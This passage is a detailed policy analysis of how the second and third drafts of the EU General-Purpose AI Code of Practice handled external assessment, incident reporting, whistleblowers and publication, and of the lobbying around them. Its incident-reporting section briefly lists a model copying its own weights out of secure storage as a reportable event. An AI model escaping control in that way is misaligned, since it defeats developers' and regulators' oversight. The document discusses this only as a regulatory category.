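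The scope shrank in another respect. The draft keeps the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, but Signatories focus their search on incidents that are "more feasible to identify", such as deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list omits only one part of the Act's definition, breaches of fundamental-rights law. A company that confirmed such a breach would still have to report it, but would have little reason to look for one.

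A practical argument for this is that a death usually leaves a record, whereas illegal discrimination may become visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions. But large-scale illegal discrimination is among the five risks that every Signatory must assess, so companies would have to examine that risk before release and could then give low priority to finding out whether the harm had occurred.

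The draft suggests ways that companies "may" find incidents, such as checking user logs, reading police and media reports, and helping outsiders report problems to the company or the authorities, but it requires none of them. ALLAI had asked in November for a formal channel through which the public could report incidents. The closest thing in the draft is the suggestion that companies help outsiders report problems.

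Unless the AI Office provides its own template, reports would cover eight elements, including the chain of events, the root cause, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what the company recommends the authorities do. Companies would keep their documentation for at least 12 months. Reporting an incident "does not constitute an admission of wrongdoing", which Caroli reads as an answer to companies' worries about liability and reputation.

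The drafters' explanation of the change on near misses is misleading. They noticed a discrepancy in the first draft, where only the more detailed provision mentioned near misses, and wrote that reporting them "has now been added as an 'encouraged' action". But Signatories had already committed in the first draft to having processes for reporting near misses to the AI Office, so the drafters turned part of a duty into a suggestion. ACT had wanted every reference to near misses deleted, and the result fell between its position and the first draft. The new text roughly defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident "was close to occurring".

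Some respondents thought that planning corrective measures in advance belonged elsewhere, and the drafters moved it to Measure 4.5 without changing its substance. They do not explain what happened to the first draft's duty to warn the AI Office of a substantial systemic risk that might materialise. Commitment 19 retains a general promise to notify the office of "substantial systemic risks where appropriate", but none of its four Measures describes how or when. ACT had asked for this duty to be removed, and ALLAI had criticised the word "substantial", which the second draft keeps.

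### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower provision grew from a few lines to more than a page. Signatories with more than 50 employees commit to setting up channels and protecting "covered persons and activities, as per Directive (EU) 2019/1937", the Whistleblower Directive. The draft then restates the Directive's main duties:

- secure and confidential internal channels for written and oral reports
- an impartial person or department that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months
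- proper records
- clear information on how to report inside and outside the company
- protection from all forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and harassment

The drafters said "a variety of stakeholders" had asked them to restate these obligations. The text is stronger than the first draft, which had no explicit ban on retaliation against staff. The legal gain is smaller, because the Directive already imposed these duties where it applied. The main benefit is probably that an employee could check the company's conduct against the Code without finding the relevant national law.

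The reference to the Directive also confirms that "covered" follows EU whistleblowing law, so staff who report a danger that breaks no rule would still lack clear protection. The main text of Commitment 18 does not address the drafters' November question about additional whistleblowing measures.

One KPI calls for anonymous internal channels "specifically for concerns related to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A concern is broader than an infringement, so such a channel could also take reports of dangers that break no rule. Other KPIs would have companies run awareness training at least once a year, record AI-related reports by type of concern, and document how long they take to respond and act. Measure 12.2 requires a public policy against retribution for people who report security problems. Moving the KPI on anonymous channels into the main text would have met much more of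 what the safety groups wanted.

Companies with fewer than 50 employees are only "encouraged" to offer similar protection. A company with exactly 50 falls into neither group, which looks like a mistake. The threshold probably matters little, since few companies that small can train a model with systemic risk. As before, Signatories would tell staff about an AI Office mailbox for whistleblowers if the office set one up.

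### Publication

The second draft cut back most on publication, the demand that the first draft had gone furthest to meet. Under Commitment 21, Signatories have to publish at least their Framework. For each model, they can publish either the Model Report or a "similar" document, and the draft gives model cards and system cards as examples. This new alternative, which is exactly what ACT had asked for in November, is the most important part of the Commitment because most large developers already published such cards.

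A Model Report would contain much more than a typical card needs to. It would compare the model's risk with and without safeguards, give the reasons for releasing it, state when the report's conclusions would no longer hold, and include reports from any external assessors who reviewed the model before release. A company that published a card instead could leave all of this out, so the public might never learn what external assessors had found.

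The drafters openly attribute the change to providers, who had told them that the duty to publish Model Reports was "overly burdensome" and went further than the Act. The duty did go further than the Act, but the complaint about burden is harder to accept. The company has to write the report for the AI Office anyway, so publishing it mainly adds the work of deciding what to redact.

The drafters also write that they "eased disclosure requirements" by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information. The first draft already allowed this, in almost the same words, where disclosure would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The second draft mainly adds the example that companies may leave out details of safety measures if publishing them would make those measures less effective. It eased disclosure more by giving companies the option to publish a card.

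The drafters also weakened the report that companies had to give the AI Office. In the first draft, it had to be the same report the companies had used to decide whether to release a model. Some respondents argued that this was onerous and that legal departments might insist on approving any research into systemic risk before it began. The drafters removed the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision. The worry about lawyers is plausible, but the AI Office, and anyone who read a published version, would now get a document written for outsiders.

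The KPIs made one improvement on the first draft, which had no publication deadlines. Companies would publish a new or updated Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. Under two separate KPIs, they would also publish a Model Report and a summary, such as a system card, within five days of the model's release in the EU. The Commitment itself requires only one of the two.

### The comments of January 2025

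Participants had until noon on 15 January to comment in writing. The working group on governance, which dealt with all four demands, met the next day, so its members had to comment before they could discuss the text with the chairs. Providers had a further workshop in the week of 20 January.

In this round's feedback form, the European Commission asked how the draft would affect safety researchers, both independent ones and those employed by Signatories. ACT replied that duties such as incident reporting could discourage independent researchers with small budgets. But Commitment 17 places the reporting duty on companies that sign the Code, not on outside researchers.

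Responses were again confidential, so the best public account of what the safety groups said is second-hand. Caroli describes a camp of "effective altruists or long-termists" who worried about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and still wanted mandatory external assessment. She reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with them. Providers were therefore not unanimous, even if the drafters treat them as a single group in their notes.

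Two months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes in the third draft that made it "harder for providers to self-exclude from independent external assessment". It evidently thought the second draft had made opting out too easy.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) is closer to the human-rights groups than to the safety groups, but like the safety groups, it asked for independent evaluation protocols and for providers' risk assessments to be public. It also counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" and asked the drafters to replace them with firm requirements. In the provisions above, such language applies to near misses, early delivery of Model Reports and whistleblower protection at small companies.

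The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee proposed that companies or the Commission maintain a register of known violations, for instance of copyright or security rules, for perhaps five years. It made the proposal in connection with the copyright chapter, but such a register would have kept records much longer than the 12 months in Commitment 17. The committee also asked for a plan for handling security breaches.

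Providers left a fuller record. Several unnamed companies set out their shared view in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which is marked confidential but is in the German parliament's lobby register. They wanted external assessment before release to be optional, and encouraged only when a company lacked expertise and also could not show that its model added no risk. This would have removed external assessment from both of the examples above that needed it, because the near-copy adds no nuclear risk and the company with the new hacking model has a capable security team.

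The companies also called non-restrictive, grey-box and white-box access "a red line". Grey-box and white-box access let a tester see some or all of a model's internal workings. The companies wanted to limit outsiders to an API, the interface through which ordinary customers send requests to a model, and to prevent assessors from publishing results on their own. Their security concern is legitimate, because access to a model's internals creates more opportunities for theft. But they overstated the draft's requirement, which was only that signatories be "working towards" giving more evaluators such access, after weighing the benefits and drawbacks for security.

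The position paper is more convincing about an inconsistency in the drafting. Measure 16.2 would have companies add outsiders' findings to the Model Report after release, but Measure 19.4 calls for that report only when the model goes on the market. On incidents, the companies wanted to investigate only a "reasonable suspicion" instead of any suspicion, and to "consider" future AI Office guidance instead of following it. They also wanted to remove any publication requirements that lacked "tangible safety benefits". They did not comment on whistleblowers.

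Two other unsigned industry papers are similar in tone and argument. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* proposes relying on outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties after release, without giving researchers unrestricted access. This is more workable than a blanket refusal, but companies would still control what researchers could examine. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warns that mandatory third-party assessment could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It also objects to companies having to release reports every six months. The draft's six-monthly duties concern repeat risk assessments and reviews of the Framework, and Commitment 21 does not require companies to publish either.

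Caroli wanted the drafters to keep working closely with industry, and argued that missing the Code's internal deadlines should not lead to fines, because those deadlines are not in the Act. She also warned that civil society and independent experts "substantially outnumber industry", which she put at roughly 20% of participants. The European Partnership for Democracy put industry at nearly half. Part of the difference may come from how they sorted participants. Caroli counted rightsholder organisations as civil society, although many represent commercial publishers and music companies.

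Signing was voluntary, which may have mattered more than numbers. If the main providers had refused to sign, the Code would have been of little use to the AI Office. The safety groups had no comparable threat. Providers still had some reason to compromise, because the Commission could have imposed common rules if they refused.

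## The third draft, March 2025: firmer testing rules, thinner protection for staff

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, nearly twelve weeks after the second. It has 18 Commitments, 16 of which apply only to models with systemic risk. The four demands are now in Commitments II.11 (outside assessment), II.12 (serious incidents), II.13 (whistleblowers) and II.16 (publication). Participants had until 30 March to comment. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on the models.

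The rules on testing before release became firmer, though a company could still avoid outside testing by showing that its new model was no riskier than an existing one. The drafters removed most of the whistleblower procedures that companies would have had to set up, but they banned retaliation against staff who warn the authorities about dangers even when no rule has been broken.

### Testing before release

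The second draft required a company to use an external assessor only for risks that met one of two tests. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires independent external assessors to examine every systemic risk the company has identified, and to do so before the model goes on the market, unless the model qualifies for an exemption (Measure II.11.1). The duty would start on 2 November 2025, three months after the AI Act's own rules for these models. The drafters added this grace period because commenters still thought there were too few mature assessors.

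One exemption covers "safely derived" models, which a company makes directly from a safe original, for instance by fine-tuning or compressing it. The original must have gone through the Code's full risk process. The new version must score no higher than the original on general benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the company must not have made changes it could expect to add capabilities or weaken safeguards. The drafters asked for critical feedback because too broad a definition could "open a big loop-hole".

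The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe as or safer than" another model with systemic risk. This one matters more, because the new model does not have to derive from the old one. The older model, or reference model, must meet four conditions:

- It is already on the market.
- It has gone through the Code's risk process and met its provider's criteria for acceptable risk, or it went on the market before 2 May 2025.
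- It has no known material safety or security flaws.
- The company can see enough of its safeguards, architecture, capabilities and risks to make the comparison.

The new model must then have no additional capabilities, modalities (such as images or sound) or affordances (such as access to tools). It must score no higher than the reference model on any benchmark for the relevant capabilities and risks. The company must also foresee no new risk scenarios and have no other reason to believe the new model is more dangerous.

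This test is much harder to meet than the second draft's "sufficient evidence" that a model added no risk. Companies usually release a new flagship model because it scores better than the last one, so on a fair reading most flagships would need outside assessment. The exemption would mainly help smaller models and minor updates. Companies would also find it difficult to use a competitor's model as the reference, because the draft assumes they have enough visibility only into their own models and fully open-source ones, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights.

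However, the reference model still does not need an outside assessment. Any model on the market before 2 May 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process, provided it meets the other conditions. A model released during the grace period could also qualify with only an internal assessment.

As in the second draft, the company would be the first to judge its own case, and the AI Office might not see the reasoning until the day of release. The second draft encouraged companies to send the Model Report two weeks before release, but the third draft removes that recommendation.

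Under the third draft, a company that needs an assessor but cannot find one may still release the model if it has used "best efforts" in its search, for example by publishing a call for at least two weeks. The second draft only required the company to justify the missing assessment. The third also requires it to take the resulting uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risk is acceptable. The company may reject an assessor who will not agree to protect confidential business information, even if no other assessor is available. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wanted a failed search to be the only ground for an exemption.

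The shortage of assessors was probably a smaller obstacle than these repeated concessions suggest. The research group Epoch AI, cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that the rules on systemic risk covered only about 25 models at the time. The institute also reports that the drafters expected the rules to apply to 5 to 15 companies at any one time.

### Whether a company could rely on its own expertise

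The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT Europe thought Measure II.11.1 strengthened outside assessment, but WITNESS (2025) objected that it left significant room to exempt companies on the basis of "internal expertise" or a similarly safe model.

WITNESS is right about similarly safe models but wrong about expertise. The Measure's wording does not let a company skip outside assessment on the grounds that its own staff are good enough. WITNESS may have been thinking of the second draft, which mentioned internal expertise, though even there expertise alone was not enough.

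The exemption still requires qualified people to carry out the benchmark comparison, but they can be the company's own employees. The draft describes a qualified team as one with several members, each of whom, for example, has a relevant PhD, has developed a widely used evaluation or has worked in the field for three years. A company with a more capable model would need an outside assessor even if its own team were excellent.

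Removing the expertise test also weakened the draft in one case. That case is the earlier example, in which the company that made the near-copy had no access to classified information about nuclear weapons. The second draft required the company to use an external assessor for the nuclear risk. The third draft requires no external assessor for any risk if the near-copy scores no higher than the original and meets the other criteria.

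The third draft would impose much stricter rules than before on the company in the other example, whose new model could find and exploit software flaws. It applies the exemption to the whole model instead of to each risk separately. Because the new hacking ability rules out the exemption, outsiders would have to assess every systemic risk the company has identified, from chemical weapons to loss of control.

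### Conditions for the assessors

The third draft gives more detail on what assessors need. Measure II.4.11, which applies to both internal and external teams, covers computing power, engineering support and access to the model without its safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time to assess most risks. Grey-box and white-box access, which providers had called a red line, remains possible where an assessment requires it, but companies should give the lowest level of access that still allows rigorous work.

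The third draft also defines independence more strictly. An assessor must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, whereas the standard in the second draft was "sufficient levels of independence". This could exclude a small testing firm that gets most of its income from one AI developer.

The second draft guaranteed that pre-release assessors could report their results independently and that the company would not retaliate by restricting their access. Measure II.11.1 of the third draft contains neither guarantee, although the definition of independence still requires that assessors be free from the company's control in their conclusions. Companies also no longer have to record where they disagree with an assessor. The Model Report only has to state "whether and how" outside assessors informed the release decision, and include or link to their reports as far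 as confidentiality agreements allow.

The third draft restored some of the role civil society had lost in open-ended red teaming. Companies would have to involve representatives of civil society, academia and other affected groups as participants where this testing is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The second draft had asked only for their "perspectives".

### Research after release

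Measure II.11.2 turns the second draft's general promise of access into a research programme. Companies would provide free API credits for non-commercial research on systemic risk. Researchers could use the released model and, under stricter selection criteria, versions without certain safeguards. These include "helpful-only" models, which developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Companies would still choose the researchers, but would have to publish their selection criteria.

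The Measure now sets out the safe harbour in detail. A company may not take legal or technical action against researchers for testing its model or publishing what they find. In return, the researchers must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure process, which can delay publication by at most 30 days unless publishing would significantly increase systemic risk.

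Providers had wanted to limit outsiders to API access and to stop assessors from publishing independently. The drafters confirmed that an API is enough but decided against the providers on publication. Overall, the new text was stronger on this part of the demand. Access to versions without safeguards is particularly useful, because a researcher who tests only the public model may learn more about its refusals than about what it can do.

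### Serious incidents

Incident reporting gained the most from the third draft. The drafters adapted the AI Act's reporting rules for high-risk AI systems and set deadlines in days for the first time:

| Event | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity incident, or theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
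| Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Companies must report immediately, and within these limits "save for exceptional circumstances". The period starts when the company learns of a cybersecurity incident or, for the other events, when it learns that its model was involved. A company must report grave physical harm if it suspects that its model caused the harm, and must report the events in the last row once it has established a "reasonable likelihood". The second draft required a report only after the company had confirmed its suspicion, so the new wording should bring cases to the AI Office sooner.

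The draft still uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is based on AI systems, but its deadlines refer to an incident or malfunction of the model. The cybersecurity row goes beyond the Act's definition to cover theft of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and cases where the model copies itself out of secure storage. A regulator would want to know about either before any harm followed.

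After the first report, the company would send an update at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report could leave out the root-cause analysis, which is sensible given the short deadlines. Companies would keep their records for at least 36 months instead of 12. The drafters also removed the instruction to concentrate on incidents that are easier to identify, which had left out breaches of fundamental-rights law.

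The third draft made reporting near misses mandatory, but in far fewer cases. The second draft had "encouraged" Signatories to report them. The third required a report on a serious incident to include any known near misses in which a similar incident had almost happened earlier. If a model nearly helped someone shut down a power grid and an engineer stopped it in time, the company would have to disclose this only if a later attempt succeeded, too late for the AI Office to use it as a warning. This was a step backwards for groups that wanted regulators to learn about problems before anyone got hurt.

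The third draft also dropped the duty to plan corrective measures in advance, because some commenters had argued that real incidents are too complex for that. Companies would instead have to add safeguards once an incident happened. The draft dropped the general promise to notify the AI Office of "substantial systemic risks" too. The closest substitute is a duty to update the Model Report when the company has reason to believe that a material change has undermined its case for the model's safety. The company would have to send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

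### Whistleblowers

Commitment II.13 is a single sentence with no Measures. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "any worker providing information about systemic risks" to the AI Office or, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must also tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such information, if one exists.

The third draft moved the list of duties from the Whistleblower Directive to a proposed recital. The drafters said some commenters feared legal confusion if the Code's summary differed from the Directive. The recital was a compromise with civil society groups and several small companies, which had wanted to keep a reference to the Directive. The legal loss is limited because the Directive still applies. But a company that failed to set up a reporting channel would no longer be breaking a commitment under the Code, nor would it have to document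 its whistleblower policy for the AI Office, as the second draft had required.

*EU's AI Code of Practice* (Maiziere, 2025), a summary for the British trade association techUK, lists whistleblowing channels among the duties in this draft. The Commitment contains no such duty. The nearest provision is Measure II.10.3, on risk culture, which mentions well-used internal channels and staff who feel comfortable speaking up. The Measure gives these only as examples of a healthy culture, and a company can satisfy it by following an existing international standard.

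The new sentence does close a gap left open since the first draft. A worker no longer has to point to an infringement, because information about a systemic risk is enough. The commitment also applies to companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the second draft had only encouraged to protect their staff. The drafters avoided the limits of the Directive by basing this "modest" requirement on Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

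However, the sentence protects only people who go to the authorities. Suppose an engineer tells her manager that a new model can help make a biological weapon, and the company fires her before she contacts anyone else. The company would not have broken Commitment II.13. If no law forbids what the company was doing with the model, the Directive may not help her either. Under the Code, workers would therefore be safer going straight to the regulator, although most companies would presumably prefer to hear of a problem first.

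The Ada Lovelace Institute described the whistleblower protections as "seemingly stripped back". That is accurate for the procedures, but the third draft also widened the protection against retaliation. Combining this wider protection with the earlier draft's internal channels would have served staff better than either draft did.

### Publication

The second draft committed companies to publishing their Framework and, for each model, either the Model Report or a similar document. Under Commitment II.16 of the third draft, signatories publish information about systemic risks only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The drafters wrote that they made this change to align the Code better with the AI Act.

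The draft does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the company would decide, at least at first. It could argue that the AI Office already had the full report and that telling the public would not reduce the risk further. CDT Europe concluded that non-disclosure had become the default. That seems right, though CDT Europe understated the change by describing the second draft as merely encouraging publication.

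When a company must publish, the requirements are somewhat better than in the second draft, which did not specify what a model card had to contain. Under Measure II.16.1, a document that replaces the Model Report must describe how the company assessed systemic risk and what it found, summarise its reasons for releasing the model, and describe its safeguards. Those reasons include whether and how outside assessors influenced the decision, so the public might at least learn that an outside assessment had taken place.

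The draft permits much the same redactions, for systemic risk and commercial sensitivity. Companies would publish the Framework "after" giving it to the AI Office, and the document on a model "after" release, with no deadline for either, so a summary published a year later would technically comply. The new condition weakened the demand more than the minimum content strengthened it.

### The end of the KPIs

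The third draft contains no KPIs, and the drafters told participants not to expect any in the final text. Maiziere called this a major change. The drafters wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. This is true of incident reporting, which had no KPIs to lose. For the other three demands, the results were uneven:

| KPI in the second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|
| Outside researchers get access within 30 days of a request | Dropped |
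| They may publish after 60 days' notice | Moved to Measure II.11.2 and shortened to at most 30 days |
| A safe-harbour policy protects researchers who act in good faith | Moved to Measure II.11.2 |
| The company runs a bug bounty programme | Only an optional example elsewhere |
| Staff have anonymous channels for concerns about models with systemic risk | Dropped |
| Awareness activities take place at least once a year | Reduced to an annual notice about the mailbox |
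| The company publishes its Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office | No deadline |
| It publishes the Model Report and a summary within five days of release | No deadline |

In their notes on model evaluations, the drafters explained that KPIs were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning a company could meet the target while missing its purpose. The objection makes sense for a target such as the hours staff spend on testing. It is a weak argument against a publication deadline or an anonymous reporting line, and the drafters did not make it for those.

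The drafters said they had never meant the KPIs to be compulsory. Still, the anonymous reporting line was the only provision for staff to report a danger internally without giving their names, and the five-day target was the only deadline for publishing risk assessment results. Anyone who wanted either in the final Code would now have to persuade the drafters to write it into a Commitment or Measure.

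### Risks to fundamental rights

The second draft required every Signatory to assess five risks. The third kept four of them, namely cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It moved the fifth, large-scale illegal discrimination, to a separate list of risks for "potential consideration", with privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. A company would have to assess a risk on this list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The drafters took this condition from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and argued that other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, deal with these problems better. CDT Europe replied that many of those laws apply to finished systems or very large platforms and would miss risks that come from the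 model itself. It also cited research in which larger models became more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understood the dialect better. The change also affected outside assessment, because external assessors examine only the risks that the company has identified. A company might therefore never have to look for dangers to fundamental rights before release, even though it would have 15 days to report a breach of fundamental-rights law. Human-rights and child-protection groups spent much of the following months trying to get these risks back onto the compulsory list, which left them less attention for the wording on testing, whistleblowers and publication.

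## The campaign between the third draft and the final text

The third draft was the last version the public saw before July 2025. After written comments closed on 30 March, the chairs revised the text in private for more than three months. Most of the detailed proposals from this period, on both sides, concerned outside assessment. Several groups complained about the commitments on whistleblowers and publication, but none appears to have published alternative wording for either.

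### The proposal for outside assessment by default

Nine days after the draft came out, Soder and Oueslati published the most specific request from the safety side. Lisa Soder worked at interface and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society, so the paper probably reflects thinking in both organisations. They made three recommendations:

- The Code should require outside assessment by default, and exempt a company only if a four-week search turns up no qualified assessor.
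- The AI Office should accredit evaluators and oversee them, so that companies can trust them with commercially sensitive information.
- The AI Office and the member states should help the market for assessment grow through grants and competitions, and should consider setting up or expanding government testing bodies.

The first recommendation would have removed the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models and replaced the third draft's example of a two-week public call with a four-week search.

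Soder and Oueslati cited scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing to argue that companies with a financial interest in the result do not check themselves reliably. They thought the risk was greater with general-purpose models, because testers have wide freedom to choose their methods and could bias the outcome. They added that EU law already requires outside checks on ordinary products such as syringes and boilers. Their closest parallel was the Digital Services Act, which requires outside audits of the largest online platforms every year, even though the technology is sensitive and the auditing field is young.

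These precedents are good evidence that outside assessment can work, but weaker evidence that the Code could require it, because in each case legislators wrote the duty into law. The AI Act itself lets most providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, assess their own compliance.

Soder and Oueslati answered the objection that testing rules would slow innovation by arguing that Europe has more to gain from using AI than from building the largest models. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up usually has to accept a large provider's model on the terms offered. Outside assessment would give the start-up independent information, and the cost would fall on companies that already spend millions or billions on training. However, start-ups would learn little unless they could see the results. The third draft had just made publication conditional, and Soder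 and Oueslati did not ask for the assessments to be public.

Their proposal would also have sent minor updates to outside assessors, who were in short supply. It might have worked better to keep the exemption for similar models but limit it to cases where outsiders had assessed the reference model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute gave a more mixed verdict and proposed no new wording. Its director, Gaia Marcus, thought the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft but called the third draft significant progress overall. She thought the Code mostly collected what companies already did or had promised under international agreements, so it would be a useful compliance tool but would not raise standards much. She welcomed the tighter rules on outside assessment and a mechanism for sharing information before release, though she wanted the drafters to make the mechanism more robust.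 She argued that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of what companies spend on computing power for training. Neither she nor Soder and Oueslati gave a figure for the cost of an assessment.

### Microsoft's amendments

On 8 April, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent a five-page paper to the economy ministry in Berlin, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The period for written comments had ended nine days earlier, but the Code also needed the approval of the AI Board, where member states sit, so companies could still try to influence the text through national governments.

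The paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, has the most exact industry amendments of the spring:

| Provision | Third draft | Microsoft's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before release (Measure II.11.1) | Required unless the model is exempt or the company finds no assessor | Optional, and encouraged only under three conditions |
| Outside research after release (Measure II.11.2) | Required | Optional |
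| Conditions for assessors (Measure II.4.11) | Access to the model's internals where the assessment needs it; detailed qualifications | Other kinds of cooperation, such as outside contributions to internal tests and bug bounties; flexible qualifications |
| Near misses (Measure II.12.2) | Companies disclose known near misses when they report a similar serious incident | Voluntary |
| Early assessment of a model's risks and the plans to limit them (Measure II.9.2) | Due four weeks after the company first notifies the AI Office of the model | Removed |

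The Code would encourage outside assessment before release only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess that risk, and the company could find a qualified assessor. The companies that build the most capable models also tend to have the largest testing teams, so the expertise condition would have excluded most of the models that worried the safety groups. Several companies had proposed nearly the same wording for the second draft, but the drafters had moved in the opposite direction.

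Elsewhere in the paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to remove Measure II.11.1. The request appears in a passage about testing finished AI systems, so the measure number is probably a mistake.

The early assessment is probably the mechanism that Marcus had welcomed. Microsoft objected that most models would still be in training after four weeks, so the AI Office would get an incomplete and misleading picture. The point about accuracy is fair, but a regulator that first sees a risk assessment on the day of release cannot influence the release. The drafters sided with Microsoft here. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a review for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, lists the removal of these assessments among the most notable changes in the final text.

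Microsoft argued that the scope of near misses was unclear and that the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. But an earlier near miss of the same kind is arguably part of the "relevant information" that companies must report about an incident. Microsoft's wider request, to limit reporting to "confirmed serious incidents", would have mattered more because it could have undone the third draft's rule that a company reports grave physical harm as soon as it suspects its model.

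Microsoft did not mention whistleblowers or the publication of safety documents. It may simply have been content with the third draft on both.

### The arguments and the replies

Industry's main argument against requiring outside assessment was legal. Microsoft cited recital 114, which allows a choice between internal and external testing. Kroet (2025), in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, reported for Euronews that DOT Europe, an internet lobby group, also complained that the AI Act does not require outside assessment. In *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, the trade association CCIA repeated its December complaint that legislators had already rejected such a requirement.

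The legal scholar Martin Ebers made a more careful version of the argument in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The Commission can approve the Code through an implementing act, which under EU case law may not amend or supplement the legislation it implements. Since Article 55 does not require independent testers, Ebers concluded that the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved the outside-assessment commitment. He stressed that he was not questioning whether the duty was reasonable.

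Ebers's argument is strongest if the Commission gives the Code general validity. If the Code stays voluntary, a company that objects can show compliance another way. He answered that the Code would in practice shape how the Commission enforced the Act against everyone, which seems right.

The safety groups never fully answered the legal objection. Soder and Oueslati defended outside assessment on its merits rather than on legal grounds. The best reply came from the drafters, who in December had used recital 114's phrase "as appropriate" to specify when a company should not rely on its own tests. That reading works well for a model with new and dangerous capabilities but less well for a rule that covers almost every model with systemic risk, so interface's broader proposal was more open to legal challenge than the draft it would have replaced.

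Microsoft also argued that there were too few assessors, that the science of evaluation was young, and that nobody had established how to tell whether an outsider's test was valid. Mandatory assessments would therefore use up limited resources for uncertain benefit. Soder and Oueslati replied that a duty would bring in more assessors, because new evaluation firms need to know they will have customers. They expected prices to fall as a result, which would most help smaller model providers, since these can't hire every kind of expert themselves. In the meantime, they argued, the four-week search would protect companies from an impossible demand.

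Soder and Oueslati have the better argument. The third draft already contained an exemption for cases where no assessor was available. A shortage of assessors justifies that exemption, but not letting a company refuse an assessor who is available. Microsoft's doubt about the validity of tests is more serious, but it also applies to a company's internal tests.

Security was a smaller part of the debate than in January, when several companies called access to a model's internals a "red line". In its April paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to put less emphasis on such access but did not cite security as a reason. Soder and Oueslati proposed accreditation to address worries about sensitive information, which the third draft's limits on access had also partly addressed.

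CCIA also argued that a Code stricter than the Act would put signatories at a disadvantage. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz, a director at the Commission until that year, and Oueslati (2025) replied that companies outside the Code would have to prove that their own methods worked equally well, which takes considerable effort. They also warned that American courts could treat a refusal to follow the Code as negligence and award punitive damages. The argument about the burden of proof is convincing, but the warning about damages is speculation about how American judges would treat a voluntary European text.

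Twelve European digital associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step in an open letter, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. They complained that the reporting obligations were still too heavy.

### Where the rights groups helped and where they competed

CDT Europe supported outside assessment and wanted the drafters to keep it, but objected that the draft did not require assessors to check whether the company had missed any risks. This gap also mattered to the safety groups, because assessors would not have to check for a new kind of danger that no one had listed.

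WITNESS asked for "robust third-party assessments by default for all GPAI models". Taken literally, this is much broader than interface's similar position, because it would include the many smaller models that Article 55 does not cover. WITNESS may have meant only models with systemic risk, since the Measure it was criticising covers only those. It also wanted a standard method of risk assessment, so that companies would not decide alone which risks counted.

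Both camps asked for transparency, but they often meant different things by it. The safety groups wanted to read companies' risk assessments. WITNESS mainly wanted people to be able to identify AI-generated text and images and trace them to the model that produced them. CAIDP complained that providers would have to disclose only their "contact details", while information on data, models and governance would be optional. It must have meant public disclosure, because the AI Act obliges providers to give technical documentation to the AI Office.

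CAIDP also repeated its request that the drafters replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". This change would have done little to get safety documents published, because the third draft's "where necessary" condition would have remained.

The camps came closest in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The version published by CDT Europe has 16 signatories, a mix of organisations and individuals. The Future Society, Pour Demain and the Ada Lovelace Institute signed alongside children's-rights and free-expression groups such as 5Rights and ARTICLE 19. They connected the list of risks to two of the safety groups' demands:

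- Outside assessments would lose some of their value if they covered only risks that the company had picked.
- Companies could argue that they did not have to share information about optional risks with the firms building on their models.

The signatories also answered the drafters' reasons for making these risks optional. The drafters had argued that many companies already used safety frameworks like the one in the Code. The signatories pointed out that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. The drafters had also argued that such harms arise in finished products, so the firms that make those products should deal with them. The signatories replied that the Act makes model providers responsible for systemic risks whatever duties other firms have. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure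 to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

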